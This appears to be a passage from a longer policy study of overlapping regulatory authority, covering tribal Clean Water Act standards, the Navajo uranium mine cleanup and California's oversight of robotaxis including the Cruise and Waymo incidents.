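
Since 2016 the EPA has read the 1987 amendment as a grant of power from Congress to eligible tribes over their entire reservations, including non-members' land, so a tribe no longer has to prove that it already had this power. The EPA had read the Clean Air Act the same way since 1998, and a federal appeals court had agreed in 2000.

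Approvals came about twice as fast after the change. Of the 84 tribes eligible by May 2023, 57 gained that status in the 24 years before it and 27 in the six years or so after.

The EPA's 2016 reading may be a less secure basis, however, because courts no longer defer to agencies as the Tenth Circuit did in Albuquerque's case. If a court rejected it, a tribe could still try to meet the *Montana* test, as the Sokaogon did.

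### Voters upstream

Martin Chavez, a former mayor of Albuquerque, told High Country News (1998) that the city should not have to pay to remove pollution that came partly from upstream industries or natural arsenic. He also worried that the Pueblo might "decide to change their mind tomorrow". If it did, the city's voters could not remove the officials responsible, because only the Pueblo's members choose its government.

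One reply is that the EPA, which wrote the permit, is part of a government that Albuquerque's residents elect, and that the city had several chances to object. The Pueblo advertised its 1991 hearing in the Albuquerque Journal and mailed the city a notice. The EPA also invited comments before it issued the permit, which the city could have challenged in court.

These procedures gave Albuquerque a hearing but little protection against a standard it considered too strict, because the EPA checked only whether the standards were too weak. Congress told the agency to create a process for resolving "unreasonable consequences" when a state and a tribe set different standards for the same water. But only the state or the tribe can start that process, and it ends in mediation or non-binding arbitration. Albuquerque would have needed New Mexico to start it, and New Mexico filed a brief defending the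 EPA's handling of the case.

A better reply is that states also set standards that bind people who can't vote there. The Arkansas plant in the 1992 case belonged to the city of Fayetteville, whose voters have no say over Oklahoma's standards. When pollution crosses a border, someone always has to live with the decisions of a government they can't vote for. Before 1992 it was the people of Isleta, who received Albuquerque's sewage. In Buzbee's example of the polluted river, the government where the fish died had no power over the farms upstream. Treatment as a state gives a downstream tribe some power over upstream pollution.

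The comparison with states works less well for non-members who live on a reservation. A person who moves from Arkansas to Oklahoma can vote there, but a non-Indian who moves to a reservation generally can't become a citizen of the tribe. Most residents of the Flathead reservation in Montana don't belong to the tribes that govern it. The EPA granted those tribes treatment as a state in 1995, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1998. Non-members can speak at tribal hearings and challenge their own permits, but federal approval gives them little protection if the standards are too strict.

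### Reservations with no standards

More than 300 tribes have reservations and could apply to set water standards. Most have not.

| | May 2023 | January 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribes eligible to set water standards | 84 | 84 | 85 |
| Tribes with approved standards | 47 | 52 | 54 |

The EPA's list of these tribes shows when each became eligible and when it first had standards approved, but not when it applied. Among the 54 tribes with approved standards, the median gap between the two dates was a little over two years. Several New Mexico pueblos received both approvals on the same day, while the gap for the Blackfeet in Montana was 12 years. Another 30 tribes are eligible but have no standards in force under the Act, including the Tulalip Tribes in Washington State, which became eligible in 1996.

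In 2023 the EPA warned that covering every reservation could take more than a decade at the existing pace. Only seven more tribes have had standards approved since then, and at that rate covering the remaining reservations would take more than a century.

By the EPA's 2023 estimate, the reservation waters without standards under the Clean Water Act included 1.9 million acres of lakes and other open water, along with rivers and streams that together ran for roughly 76,000 miles. About 550,000 people lived on those reservations. The waters still had some protection, because national technology-based limits applied to them and EPA permit writers could borrow standards from a state downstream. The figures don't show how many of the waters were polluted.

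The EPA could write the missing standards itself, and it has tried twice. On 18 January 2001, two days before the Clinton administration ended, Administrator Carol Browner determined that these waters needed standards and signed a proposal. The EPA withdrew the proposal on 22 January, under the new administration, before it was published. Browner's determination remained in force. The Act requires an Administrator who makes such a determination to propose standards "promptly", but the EPA did not propose them again until 2023.

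That proposal would have set default standards for reservations without their own, and tribes could have asked the EPA to exclude them. In earlier consultations, most of the tribal governments that commented supported the idea, but some saw it as an infringement on their sovereignty. States questioned the EPA's authority and worried about the effect on upstream dischargers. In January 2025, ten days before another change of administration, the EPA's *Federal Baseline Water Quality Standards for Indian Reservations; Withdrawal of Proposed Rule* (2025) withdrew the proposal. The agency said it had run out of time and would rather help tribes write their own standards. One more tribe has since become eligible.

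This is close to under-regulation as defined earlier. The responsible authority decided that standards were necessary, and 25 years later most reservations still lack them, although it is uncertain how much pollution they would have prevented. Melissa Kay, writing for the Native American Rights Fund, expects recent cuts at the EPA to weaken its oversight further. Reservations without tribal programmes would be hurt most, because the EPA is usually their only regulator under the Act.

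### Oklahoma takes over

In Oklahoma the state regulates much of the reservation land. A provision in a 2005 transport law that applies only to Oklahoma lets the state ask to extend any environmental programme the EPA has approved for the rest of the state to Indian country. The EPA "shall approve" the request "without any further demonstration of authority". The same law requires tribes in Oklahoma to reach an agreement with the state before they can gain treatment as a state.

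Before *McGirt*, Oklahoma regulated most of its eastern half on the assumption that the reservations there no longer existed. Thirteen days after the ruling, Governor Kevin Stitt invoked the 2005 law. The EPA consulted 38 tribes over three weeks and granted the request in its *Approval of State of Oklahoma Request Under Section 10211(a)* (2020). The approval excludes trust land, individual Indians' allotments and some land that tribes own outright, so it applies mainly to privately owned land on reservations.

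The Biden administration reconsidered the decision for more than three years while the state remained in charge. The EPA's *State of Oklahoma Request Under Section 10211(a)* (2025), issued a week before that administration ended, acknowledged that three weeks had been too short and that the agency knew of no comparable federal law. It approved the state's request again, on the condition that Oklahoma consult the affected tribes about its regulatory decisions. Governor Kevin Stitt's office objected to the condition as a burden on the state in *Governor Kevin Stitt Condemns EPA's Last-Minute Overreach* (2025).

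The condition was due to take effect in mid-May 2025. That month the new Administrator, Lee Zeldin, removed it because he believed the 2005 law gave the EPA no discretion to impose it. OK Energy Today's *EPA stands by Oklahoma Corporation Commission in environmental enforcement powers* (2025) quotes Zeldin as wanting to "steady the shifting landscape" of the agency's decisions.

The Pawnee Nation challenged the EPA in court and lost, 2–1, in October 2026. *Court Upholds Environmental Protection Agency's Authority Over Tribal Lands in Oklahoma* (Wild, 2026) described the ruling as a victory for the EPA's authority, but in practice the ruling leaves the state in charge. KTOK's *Judges Uphold Trump Rollback Of Tribal Consultation Rules* (2026) reported that Oklahoma may enforce pollution rules on tribal lands without consulting the tribes.

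The arrangement makes one government clearly responsible. Without it, the EPA would have had to take over many programmes across eastern Oklahoma at once, and it might have struggled as federal prosecutors did. But the tribes, which had questioned how well the state regulated these areas, lost the regular consultation they would have had if the EPA were the main regulator.

Companies can still face competing demands under this arrangement. The January 2025 decision did not change tribes' powers under their own laws, and the Cheyenne and Arapaho Tribes have since created an environmental agency and told oil and gas operators by letter that the agency intends to regulate them. The chair of the state commission that oversees the industry responded that the letter should not "upend the flow of business".

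### A mine on the Menominee River

The Menominee Indian Tribe of Wisconsin traces its origin to the banks of the Menominee River, which forms part of the Wisconsin-Michigan border. Its ancestors' burial mounds are there, and its members return for ceremonies. Aquila Resources planned the Back Forty mine on the Michigan side and needed a permit to fill wetlands.

The Army Corps of Engineers normally issues such permits, but in 1984 the EPA let Michigan issue them for many of its waters. The Clean Water Act does not let states take over permitting for waters that can carry interstate commerce. In August 2017 the tribe wrote to both federal agencies, arguing that this stretch of the river should return to federal control because traffic on the river had grown, partly through riverboat tourism. Under federal control, the tribe could probably take part in a federal environmental review and ask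 for consultation, neither of which Michigan's process guaranteed.

The Corps replied that Michigan was in charge. The EPA sent a six-sentence reply that did not address the argument and offered a phone call. The tribe sued both agencies. Meanwhile, the EPA objected to Michigan's draft permit, then withdrew its objections after the state agreed to further conditions, such as monitoring the effect of dust on nearby wetlands. Michigan issued the permit in June 2018.

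In *Menominee Indian Tribe of Wisconsin v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), the Seventh Circuit's judges sympathised with the tribe but gave it no relief. Federal courts can review only an agency's final actions, and the two letters only restated a decision from 1984. The court also refused to hear the tribe's challenge to the EPA's withdrawal of its objections, because no statute or regulation specified when the agency should withdraw an objection and the judges therefore had no standard to apply. The federal duty to consult tribes about historic sites did not apply either, because the mine had neither federal funding nor a federal licence.

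At oral argument the agencies said for the first time that the tribe could have filed a formal petition to change the 1984 rule. The court could not understand why they had not said so in 2017, and wrote that the tribe "got the runaround". By 2020 a petition might have been too late to affect the permit. Judge Hamilton, who agreed with the result, thought there was a substantial question whether Michigan still had lawful authority over that stretch of river. He called a federal reassessment long overdue.

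The court left the tribe to pursue its case through Michigan's state process, where the administrative judge had refused to consider the federal questions. In January 2021 the judge nevertheless ruled that Michigan should not have granted the permit.

Treatment as a state would not have helped the Menominee, because the mine site and that stretch of river are outside their reservation. It did help the Fond du Lac Band in Minnesota, which has had approved water standards since 2001. The Corps issued a federal wetlands permit for the NorthMet copper mine upstream in March 2019. The EPA notified the band that the mine's discharges might affect its waters only in June 2021, after the band had sued over the missing notice. The notice gave the band the right to object and have a hearing. In 2023 the Corps revoked the permit because the permit did not ensure that the mine would meet the band's standards.

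Even a tribe with approved standards has a weaker position when a state issues the permit. The EPA can object to a state permit that would violate a downstream tribe's standards, but the Seventh Circuit leaves that decision to the agency, so the tribe can't get that court to overrule the EPA if it doesn't object.

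## Abandoned uranium mines on the Navajo Nation

Congress allowed tribes to administer Clean Water Act programs in 1987, a year after the last uranium mine on the Navajo reservation closed. By then mining companies had abandoned more than 500 mines on or near the reservation, often leaving piles of radioactive rock without warning signs. Five federal agencies, three states and the Navajo Nation had some responsibility for the mines, the mills that processed the ore, or the people who lived nearby. Yet in 2007 serious cleanup was under way at only one mine.

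### Who bought the ore and who warned the miners

The federal government created the uranium mining industry because it needed uranium for nuclear weapons. According to GAO's *Uranium Contamination* (2014), the government was the only customer for processed uranium from 1947 to 1965. The Atomic Energy Commission, then in charge of making the weapons, guaranteed minimum prices, paid bonuses for ore from new sites and helped with roads. The Interior Department and the Navajo Nation leased the land to private companies, and the department's Bureau of Indian Affairs (BIA) later issued leases too.

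As *Once Upon a Mine* recounts, researchers had noticed high rates of lung cancer among uranium miners in Europe by 1879 and suspected radiation by the 1930s. The main cause is radon, a gas that forms as the ore decays and leaves radioactive particles in the lungs. Ventilation removes much of it. But the Commission held that its powers began only once the ore left the ground, so it left mine safety to state inspectors, whose authority on a reservation was doubtful. The federal government did not limit radon in the mines until the late 1960s.

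The Public Health Service began studying the miners in 1950. Its researchers gained access to the mines by agreeing with the owners not to alarm the workers. George Tutt, a former miner, recalled feeling lucky to have a job within walking distance, and said "we were not told" what the work would do to them later.

*Radon exposure and lung cancer* covers 4,137 men who had worked in uranium mines on the Colorado Plateau, which includes much of the reservation. All had a health screening between 1950 and 1960, and researchers tracked their deaths until 2005. Among men who had never smoked, those with the least radon exposure died of lung cancer at a quarter of the expected rate, probably because the comparison population included smokers. Those with the most exposure died of it at 6.3 times the expected rate. Of the 76 men who had never smoked and died of lung cancer, 34 were American Indian.

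Navajo miners and their families sued the United States for failing to warn them and lost in *Begay v. United States* (1985). The court treated the decision not to warn them as a policy judgement, so the government was immune. Congress created a compensation programme for uranium miners in 1990, but living beside a mine does not by itself qualify anyone for it.

Much less is known about the health of those neighbours. GAO found in 2014 that nobody had done a comprehensive study of it. A study of Navajo mothers and babies started recruiting only in 2013, after a White House office took more than 300 days to grant an approval due within 60.

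### Thirty years of partial measures

In 1975 Joseph Hans, a radiation expert at the EPA, tested 37 homes near an abandoned mill in Cane Valley, by the Arizona–Utah line. At least 17 contained radioactive ore or mill waste, which residents had used as building material. Hans urged EPA headquarters to clean up the worst homes or move the families out, but both headquarters and the Indian Health Service refused. He concluded that there was no money for the work, and went back with a translator to tell the families they had a problem he could not fix. *The Health and Environmental Impacts of Uranium Contamination in the Navajo Nation* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2008), the transcript of a 2007 hearing, includes this account.

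In 1978, Congress ordered the Department of Energy, the Atomic Energy Commission's successor, to clean up old mill sites, including four on the reservation, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission checking the work. The department spent $137 million cleaning up the surface of those four sites. But the law did not cover mines, and the department's authority to clean up the surface expired in 1998. Erosion later exposed more radioactive waste across Highway 160 from the old mill near Tuba City. A department official told the 2007 hearing that the waste probably came from the mill and that the department was capable of removing it but had not asked Congress to renew its authority.

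On 16 July 1979 a dam broke at a mill near Church Rock, New Mexico, just outside the reservation. It released 94 million gallons of radioactive waste into the Puerco River, which Navajo families used to water their livestock. GAO calls it the largest release of radioactive material in the United States. New Mexico had licensed the mill under an agreement with the federal government. The governor declined the Navajo Nation's request to seek a federal disaster declaration. The company removed a small part of the contaminated sediment, and the mill reopened before the end of the year. Navajo officials often compare this response with the one to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant four months earlier, which released less radioactive material but got far more attention.

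The Superfund law of 1980 finally gave one agency, the EPA, clear power over the mines. It could order their past or present owners and operators to clean up, or do the work itself and charge them for it. But the Superfund trust fund pays for long-term cleanup only at sites on the National Priorities List, and a site scores higher for listing if it endangers more people. Navajo families live far apart, and the EPA listed no Navajo mine until 2024.

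By 2007 each authority could have done more, and each had some explanation for why it hadn't:

| Authority | What it could have done | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, then Department of Energy | Made ventilation a condition of buying ore; asked Congress for power over mines | Claimed no authority over mines |
| Bureau of Indian Affairs | Insisted on safety and cleanup when leasing land | Priority of the weapons programme; no cleanup expertise |
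| EPA | Moved families out of radioactive homes; ordered mine cleanups after 1980 | Little money; waited for the Navajo Nation to test some homes |
| Indian Health Service | Warned families and supplied clean water | Little money |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Asked Congress for power over mines | Authority over mills only |
| States | Inspected mines; supervised the Church Rock mill | Doubtful authority on the reservation, though not at Church Rock |
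| Navajo Nation | Refused leases; tested and cleaned up sites | Little money; no control over federal agencies |

The Navajo Nation did more than the other regulators, with fewer resources. Its reclamation programme sealed or stabilised more than 900 shafts, pits and other mine features by 2005, though this work mainly addressed the danger of falls and collapses. When the EPA declined to investigate the waste along Highway 160, the tribe's environmental agency paid for a study.

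### A plan with names and dates

At the hearing in October 2007, Representative Tom Davis complained that each agency "can point to the others when hard questions arise". The testimony supported him and is unusually direct evidence of a regulatory commons. Jerry Gidner, the BIA's director, said that the duty to protect tribes belonged to the entire federal government, and admitted that he had not asked the other agencies to budget for the cleanup. The EPA's regional administrator said that a study completed in 2006 had identified 33 homes that might be radioactive. His agency was waiting for the Navajo Nation to sample them and did not know whether anyone lived there.

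The committee then asked the five agencies for a plan with specific objectives and dates, and for a list of any new powers or money they needed. The first plan, of June 2008, had eight objectives. Each had a lead agency and targets for the end of 2012, including these:

| Task | Lead agency | Target | Result by the end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen mines | EPA | Up to 250 | 521 |
| Test homes and other structures | EPA | Up to 500 | 878 |
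| Test unregulated water sources | EPA | Up to 70 | 97 |
| Highway 160 waste | Department of Energy | Decide on an approach | Removed |
| Northeast Church Rock mine | EPA | Finish cleanup | Final cleanup not begun |
| Tuba City Dump | BIA | Finish cleanup | Still under study |

GAO judged that the agencies had met their targets for six of the eight objectives. The two they missed were the only ones that required them to finish cleaning up a particular site. Most of the others required testing, planning or continuing existing work, although the EPA also replaced or paid for 31 contaminated structures.

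GAO attributed most of the success to money. The agencies spent $121 million on this work from 2008 to 2012, compared with about $42 million in the previous five years. With $5 million that Congress appropriated in 2009, for instance, the Department of Energy and the Navajo agency removed the Highway 160 waste.

The agencies never told Congress how much work remained in total or what it would cost, so GAO made a rough estimate for the 43 most dangerous mines. It assumed that the government would have to pay for half of the 42 that still needed work. The EPA's regional budget had paid for one such cleanup, at the Skyline mine, in five years. At that rate, cleaning up 21 more mines would take 105 years.

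### What the plans have achieved

Settlements have since made that estimate too pessimistic. EPA's *Navajo Nation Abandoned Uranium Mines Cleanup*, a web page updated in June 2026, values the agency's agreements at more than $1.7 billion. About $1 billion of that came from the bankruptcy of the chemical company Tronox, for around 50 mines. The federal government has also paid, under a 2020 settlement with the Navajo Nation over work at 24 priority mines. Heinsius (2020), in *Navajo And Federal Officials Agree To Clean Up 24 Priority Abandoned Uranium*, reported that this work and a water study would together cost more than $16.7 million.

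Progress on the ground is much slower. A third plan runs from 2020 to 2029, and the yearly figures in EPA's *2025-2026 Annual Progress Update to Address Uranium Contamination on Navajo Nation* (2026) add up as follows:

| | End of 2025 | Goal for the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Funded mines | 252 | 252 |
| Detailed assessment finished | 105 | 252 |
| Remedy chosen | 19 | 87 |
| Final cleanup begun | 2 | 20 |

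Even if the EPA meets every goal, it will not have begun final cleanup at 232 of the funded mines by the end of the decade. Some of those may not need it, and EPA's *Progress Update* (2025) counted 29 mines where crews had already removed soil, stabilised waste or put up fences. But more than 200 other mines have no cleanup money. In 2026 the EPA also set goals in cubic yards of waste. These include all waste for which the agency has decided on a cleanup, even if no one has moved it, so they are further from what residents want than they sound.

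Consultation and separate approvals delayed the cleanup of the Northeast Church Rock mine, which was due by 2012 under the 2008 plan. The EPA spent two extra years consulting residents before it decided in 2011 to move about a million cubic yards of waste to the old mill site less than a mile away. A different EPA regional office manages the mill site, and its approval took 18 months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then had to amend the site's licence. In August 2025, the companies responsible agreed to a $63 million cleanup, which was due to begin in 2026 and take four years.

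That comes to about $63 a cubic yard. At Mesa V, a group of three small mines in the Lukachukai Mountains, the EPA is spending $13 million to bury 13,000 cubic yards, or $1,000 a cubic yard. The mountains have 88 mines, so the remaining cost depends heavily on how many small, remote sites need the same treatment.

Finding somewhere to put the waste is also difficult. The Navajo Nation has long wanted it off Navajo land. The EPA plans to send over a million cubic yards from two groups of mines to a new site near Thoreau, New Mexico, where permits alone may take two to four years. In the Navajo Nation Council's *Resources and Development Committee meets with U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a Navajo official objected that the Nation had not approved that site, and the EPA's regional Superfund director replied that no other location in New Mexico had the state's support. Navajo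 legislators have proposed another site, near Ambrosia Lake, and say the state is open to it.

### Was overlap the cause?

Secrecy kept miners in the 1950s from protecting themselves or suing. But after 1975 the EPA knew which homes were radioactive, so secrecy can't explain what happened then.

Political weakness explains more of the slow cleanup on the Navajo Nation than the division of work among federal agencies does. Grand Junction, Colorado, about 200 miles from the reservation, also had homes, schools and churches contaminated with uranium mill waste, and the government cleaned them up at a cost of more than $500 million. The committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, credited residents who organised and a local congressman, Wayne Aspinall, who chaired the House committee responsible for the Interior Department. Federal agencies divided the work in much the same way in both places, so that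 division can't be the whole explanation. But the comparison is imperfect, because a compact town is easier to clean up than homes scattered across a reservation the size of West Virginia.

Many of the mining companies have disappeared, and the EPA struggles to trace the owners of mines abandoned more than 50 years ago. But Superfund can also require payment from the federal government, which bought the ore and held title to the tribe's land. When a company was missing, the government owed more, and Congress could have provided the money at any time.

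Overlap probably mattered most between 1980 and 2007. Before then, the problem was closer to a gap in authority, since no federal agency had clear power to clean up the mines. From 1980 the EPA had that power, but several other agencies shared responsibility for the land and the people, and no agency was accountable for the whole problem. Each could turn down a request such as Hans's with few consequences.

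The 2008 plan addressed that problem, but spending nearly tripled at the same time, so the plan's results don't isolate the effect of the names and dates. A later exchange suggests that they were not enough. In 2013, after the EPA and the Department of Energy had worked under a joint plan for five years, the EPA asked the department to help pay for dangerous mines that had no surviving company. The department replied that it had neither the budget nor the legal authority.

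Naming a lead agency has at least made complaints more specific. In the Navajo Nation Council's *Resources and Development Committee presses Congress to hold federal agencies accountable* (2026), the committee's chair, Brenda Jesus, said the five agencies still "work in silos" and called for a joint congressional hearing. She also named the EPA's regional office as the biggest barrier, because it would not adopt the Nation's proposals for treating and storing the waste.

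## Driverless cars in California

Responsibility for road safety was once divided more clearly than responsibility for the uranium mines, which was muddled from the start. For about fifty years, the federal government regulated the car and each state regulated the person driving it. Software that drives a car falls into both categories. In California, a federal agency, two state agencies and the cities where robotaxis operate all have some part in dealing with it.

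### Regulating the car and the driver separately

Congress set up federal regulation of car safety in 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, but it doesn't approve models before sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, much as Kalshi certifies its own contracts, and NHTSA can later investigate defects and order a recall. If a federal standard covers an aspect of a car's performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical. States decide who may drive, write the traffic rules and handle most lawsuits over crashes.

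A state can fine a person who drives past a stopped school bus. If software makes the same mistake, it is both bad driving and a possible defect in the car. NHTSA partly recognized this overlap in 2016, when it told Google that it would treat a self-driving system as the "driver" in some of the agency's standards. But no federal standard tests how well such a system drives, so nothing prevented California from writing its own rules.

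According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends. This would be close to a federal driving test. It could also help companies resist state rules without a new statute, because a state requirement on the same behaviour might then have to match the federal one. The agency has also proposed no longer requiring a manual brake pedal in cars that no human will drive.

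### Who can do what

A company that wants to run robotaxis in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may charge passengers.

| | Rules it sets | What it learns | What it can stop or punish |
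|---|---|---|---|
| **NHTSA** | Vehicle standards | Crash reports, recall filings, complaints | Can order a recall after an investigation; can seek fines |
| **DMV** | Conditions for testing and deployment | Crash reports, reports of stranded cars, police notices | Can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit in California |
| **CPUC** | Conditions for paid passenger service | Company filings and answers to its questions | Can suspend passenger service; can impose fines |
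| **Police and fire departments** | Temporary no-go zones in emergencies | What officers see and what callers report | Can order cars out of an emergency zone |
| **Cities** | Parking rules | Residents' complaints | Can fine illegally parked cars |

Either state agency can keep a paid service off the road, so a robotaxi company is in the same position as the Sardinian resort developer. Approval can take months. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, submitted one filing to the utilities commission in January 2026 and supplemented it in May, and the approval took effect in August (CPUC 2026).

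Cities have no such veto. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority asked the CPUC to refuse Waymo permission to operate commercially throughout the city. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes the authority's evidence, which included emergency calls about stalled cars that had blocked traffic for a few minutes to hours. The CPUC approved the expansion that August. A bill to give cities a say over robotaxis failed in 2024.

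A blackout on 20 December 2025 put out San Francisco's traffic lights and showed the limits of the city's power over driverless cars. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally.

State rules now require companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local officials can also declare a no-go zone, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. This gives fire departments power over the cars in an emergency, but the DMV still decides whether to punish a company that ignores the order. The rules didn't satisfy San Francisco. DiFeliciantonio (2026),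 in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, reported that the city was seeking help from federal officials after traffic jams on 4 July.

### What Cruise showed its regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. In August 2023, days after the CPUC allowed it to offer paid rides around the clock, its cars froze at intersections and got in the way of emergency crews. One collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke the company's permit. It considered both too drastic, so it got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

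On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as its software steered it toward the side of the road. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began briefing officials.

| | What Cruise disclosed | First response | Later penalty |
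|---|---|---|---|
| **DMV** | Showed a video on 3 October that, according to the DMV, ended before the dragging; sent the full video on 13 October | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October | No fine |
| **CPUC** | Left out the dragging in a call on 3 October; sent the full video on 19 October | Suspended passenger service on 24 October | $112,500 |
| **NHTSA** | Left the dragging out of its first written crash reports | Opened an investigation on 16 October into how Cruise cars behaved near pedestrians | $1.5 million |
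| **Justice Department** | Not briefed; prosecuted Cruise over a false report to NHTSA | Criminal case settled in November 2024 | $500,000 |

Cruise disputed that it had cut the video short. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm the company hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the whole recording over a poor internet connection. They had decided to rely on the video to show what happened, so nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed bad leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive them.

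NHTSA opened the first investigation, and 22 days after the crash the DMV became the first regulator to take the cars off the road. Overlap helped, because the DMV said it had learned about the dragging from another government agency, and it then demanded the full video. A single regulator that had seen only the short version might have believed it for longer. This supports Landau's case for duplication, although every regulator depended on the same company for the recording.

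The fines, about $2.1 million in total, mattered little to General Motors compared with the loss of the permit. Cruise never regained permission to run without a human driver, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024. The woman settled with Cruise for between $8 million and $12 million, according to news reports. Unlike the pesticide law that defeated John Durnell's claim, the federal vehicle safety law says that meeting a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability at common law. The Supreme Court has still blocked some lawsuits that conflicted with a particular standard, but no federal standard covers driving software, so a suit over that software would have none to conflict with.

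State and federal powers had complemented each other better in 2021, when a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit. NHTSA then found that rounding errors had caused the driving software to shut down, and that the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code in the three affected cars.

### Waymo's closed lanes

The DMV gained a wider choice of penalties in April 2026. It can now limit a company's fleet size, hours, area or type of road. It had been able to limit Cruise in this way only by persuading the company to agree. The DMV soon had reason to use its new powers against Waymo.

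Waymo's cars had already driven past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times that month. The company's safety committee restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The company stopped freeway driving again, decided on a recall on 8 June, and began updating 3,871 vehicles the following week. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

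Waymo owns its cars and can send them new software, so the recall consisted mainly of an update and a report to NHTSA. Recalls in this industry rarely involve taking a car to a garage, and NHTSA doesn't have to approve a software fix before the cars return to the road.

The fix failed in November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in California starting 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", as KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reported. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

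The public learned of the order only on 17 November, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. That day Waymo announced it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. California's order did not apply in Arizona or Texas, so the wider pause was the company's decision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports that the California incidents involved no collisions or injuries and that the cars kept running on ordinary streets.

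Waymo filed two federal recalls on 19 November, eight days after California's ban took effect. They cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it filed. The other concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to the second recall, in which a car was following an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this problem on 6 November.

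Waymo's problems with school buses followed the same pattern as those with construction zones. In late 2025 it issued a recall to update its software after its cars had passed school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026 NHTSA began asking whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the update.

None of the regulators had a good way to detect the freeway problem early. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, and California's new rules also require them to report cars stranded in traffic, which the DMV used to learn about from social media and the news. Neither requirement covers a car that drives through a closed construction lane without hitting anything or getting stranded. People at Waymo were probably the first to know about the Phoenix incidents, apart from anyone working in those lanes.

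Once the regulators did know, they had very different powers to respond. NHTSA has authority nationwide, but it must investigate and let the manufacturer respond before it can order a recall. The DMV could act within days, but only in California. Waymo's pause was nationwide, so other states benefited from an order they hadn't had to issue. This was fortunate, since a company less worried about its reputation could have kept driving on freeways outside California.

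### Traffic offences with no driver to cite

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn. They let it go because California officers ticket drivers for moving violations, and the car had no driver. Texas had avoided this problem in 2017 with a law that treats the owner of the driving system as the operator when the car breaks a traffic law.

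Cities could always ticket driverless cars for illegal parking, because a parking ticket goes to the vehicle's owner. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) gives San Francisco's figures for Waymo from January 2025 to mid-July 2026 as 8,309 parking tickets and $957,008 in fines, or about $115 a ticket. During that year and a half, the city could not fine Waymo for running a red light.

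California responded with a 2024 law that lets police, starting in 2026, issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance." The notice is weaker than an ordinary ticket, although the DMV describes the law as allowing police to cite companies for moving violations. The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers. The company then has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the driving was dangerous.

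The legislators' background paper points out two weaknesses in the law. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy of their notices, so the department may depend on the company to report its own offences. The law also sets no penalty, whereas human drivers pay fines and eventually lose their licences if they get enough tickets. In June it was unclear what the DMV would do with the notices.

The lack of a fine may matter less than it seems, because a few hundred dollars would be a negligible expense for Alphabet, Waymo's parent company. All of Waymo's cars run similar software, so ten notices for the same mistake could reveal a fault in the whole fleet. The DMV can respond to such a pattern by restricting the permit, but only if it receives the notices. Requiring police to send them directly to the DMV would probably do more good than a fine. It is too early to tell whether the notices have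 changed how the cars drive.

### How safe the cars are

Waymo's main defence is its overall safety record. The company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have been.

Outsiders can check part of this because companies' crash reports to NHTSA are public. Estimating how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets is harder, especially since people don't report every minor crash. In a 2024 study with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re instead used insurance claims from 25.3 million miles. It found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Claims usually come from the other people in a crash, so they rely less on Waymo's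 reporting, but the study was not fully independent because Waymo took part in this one too.

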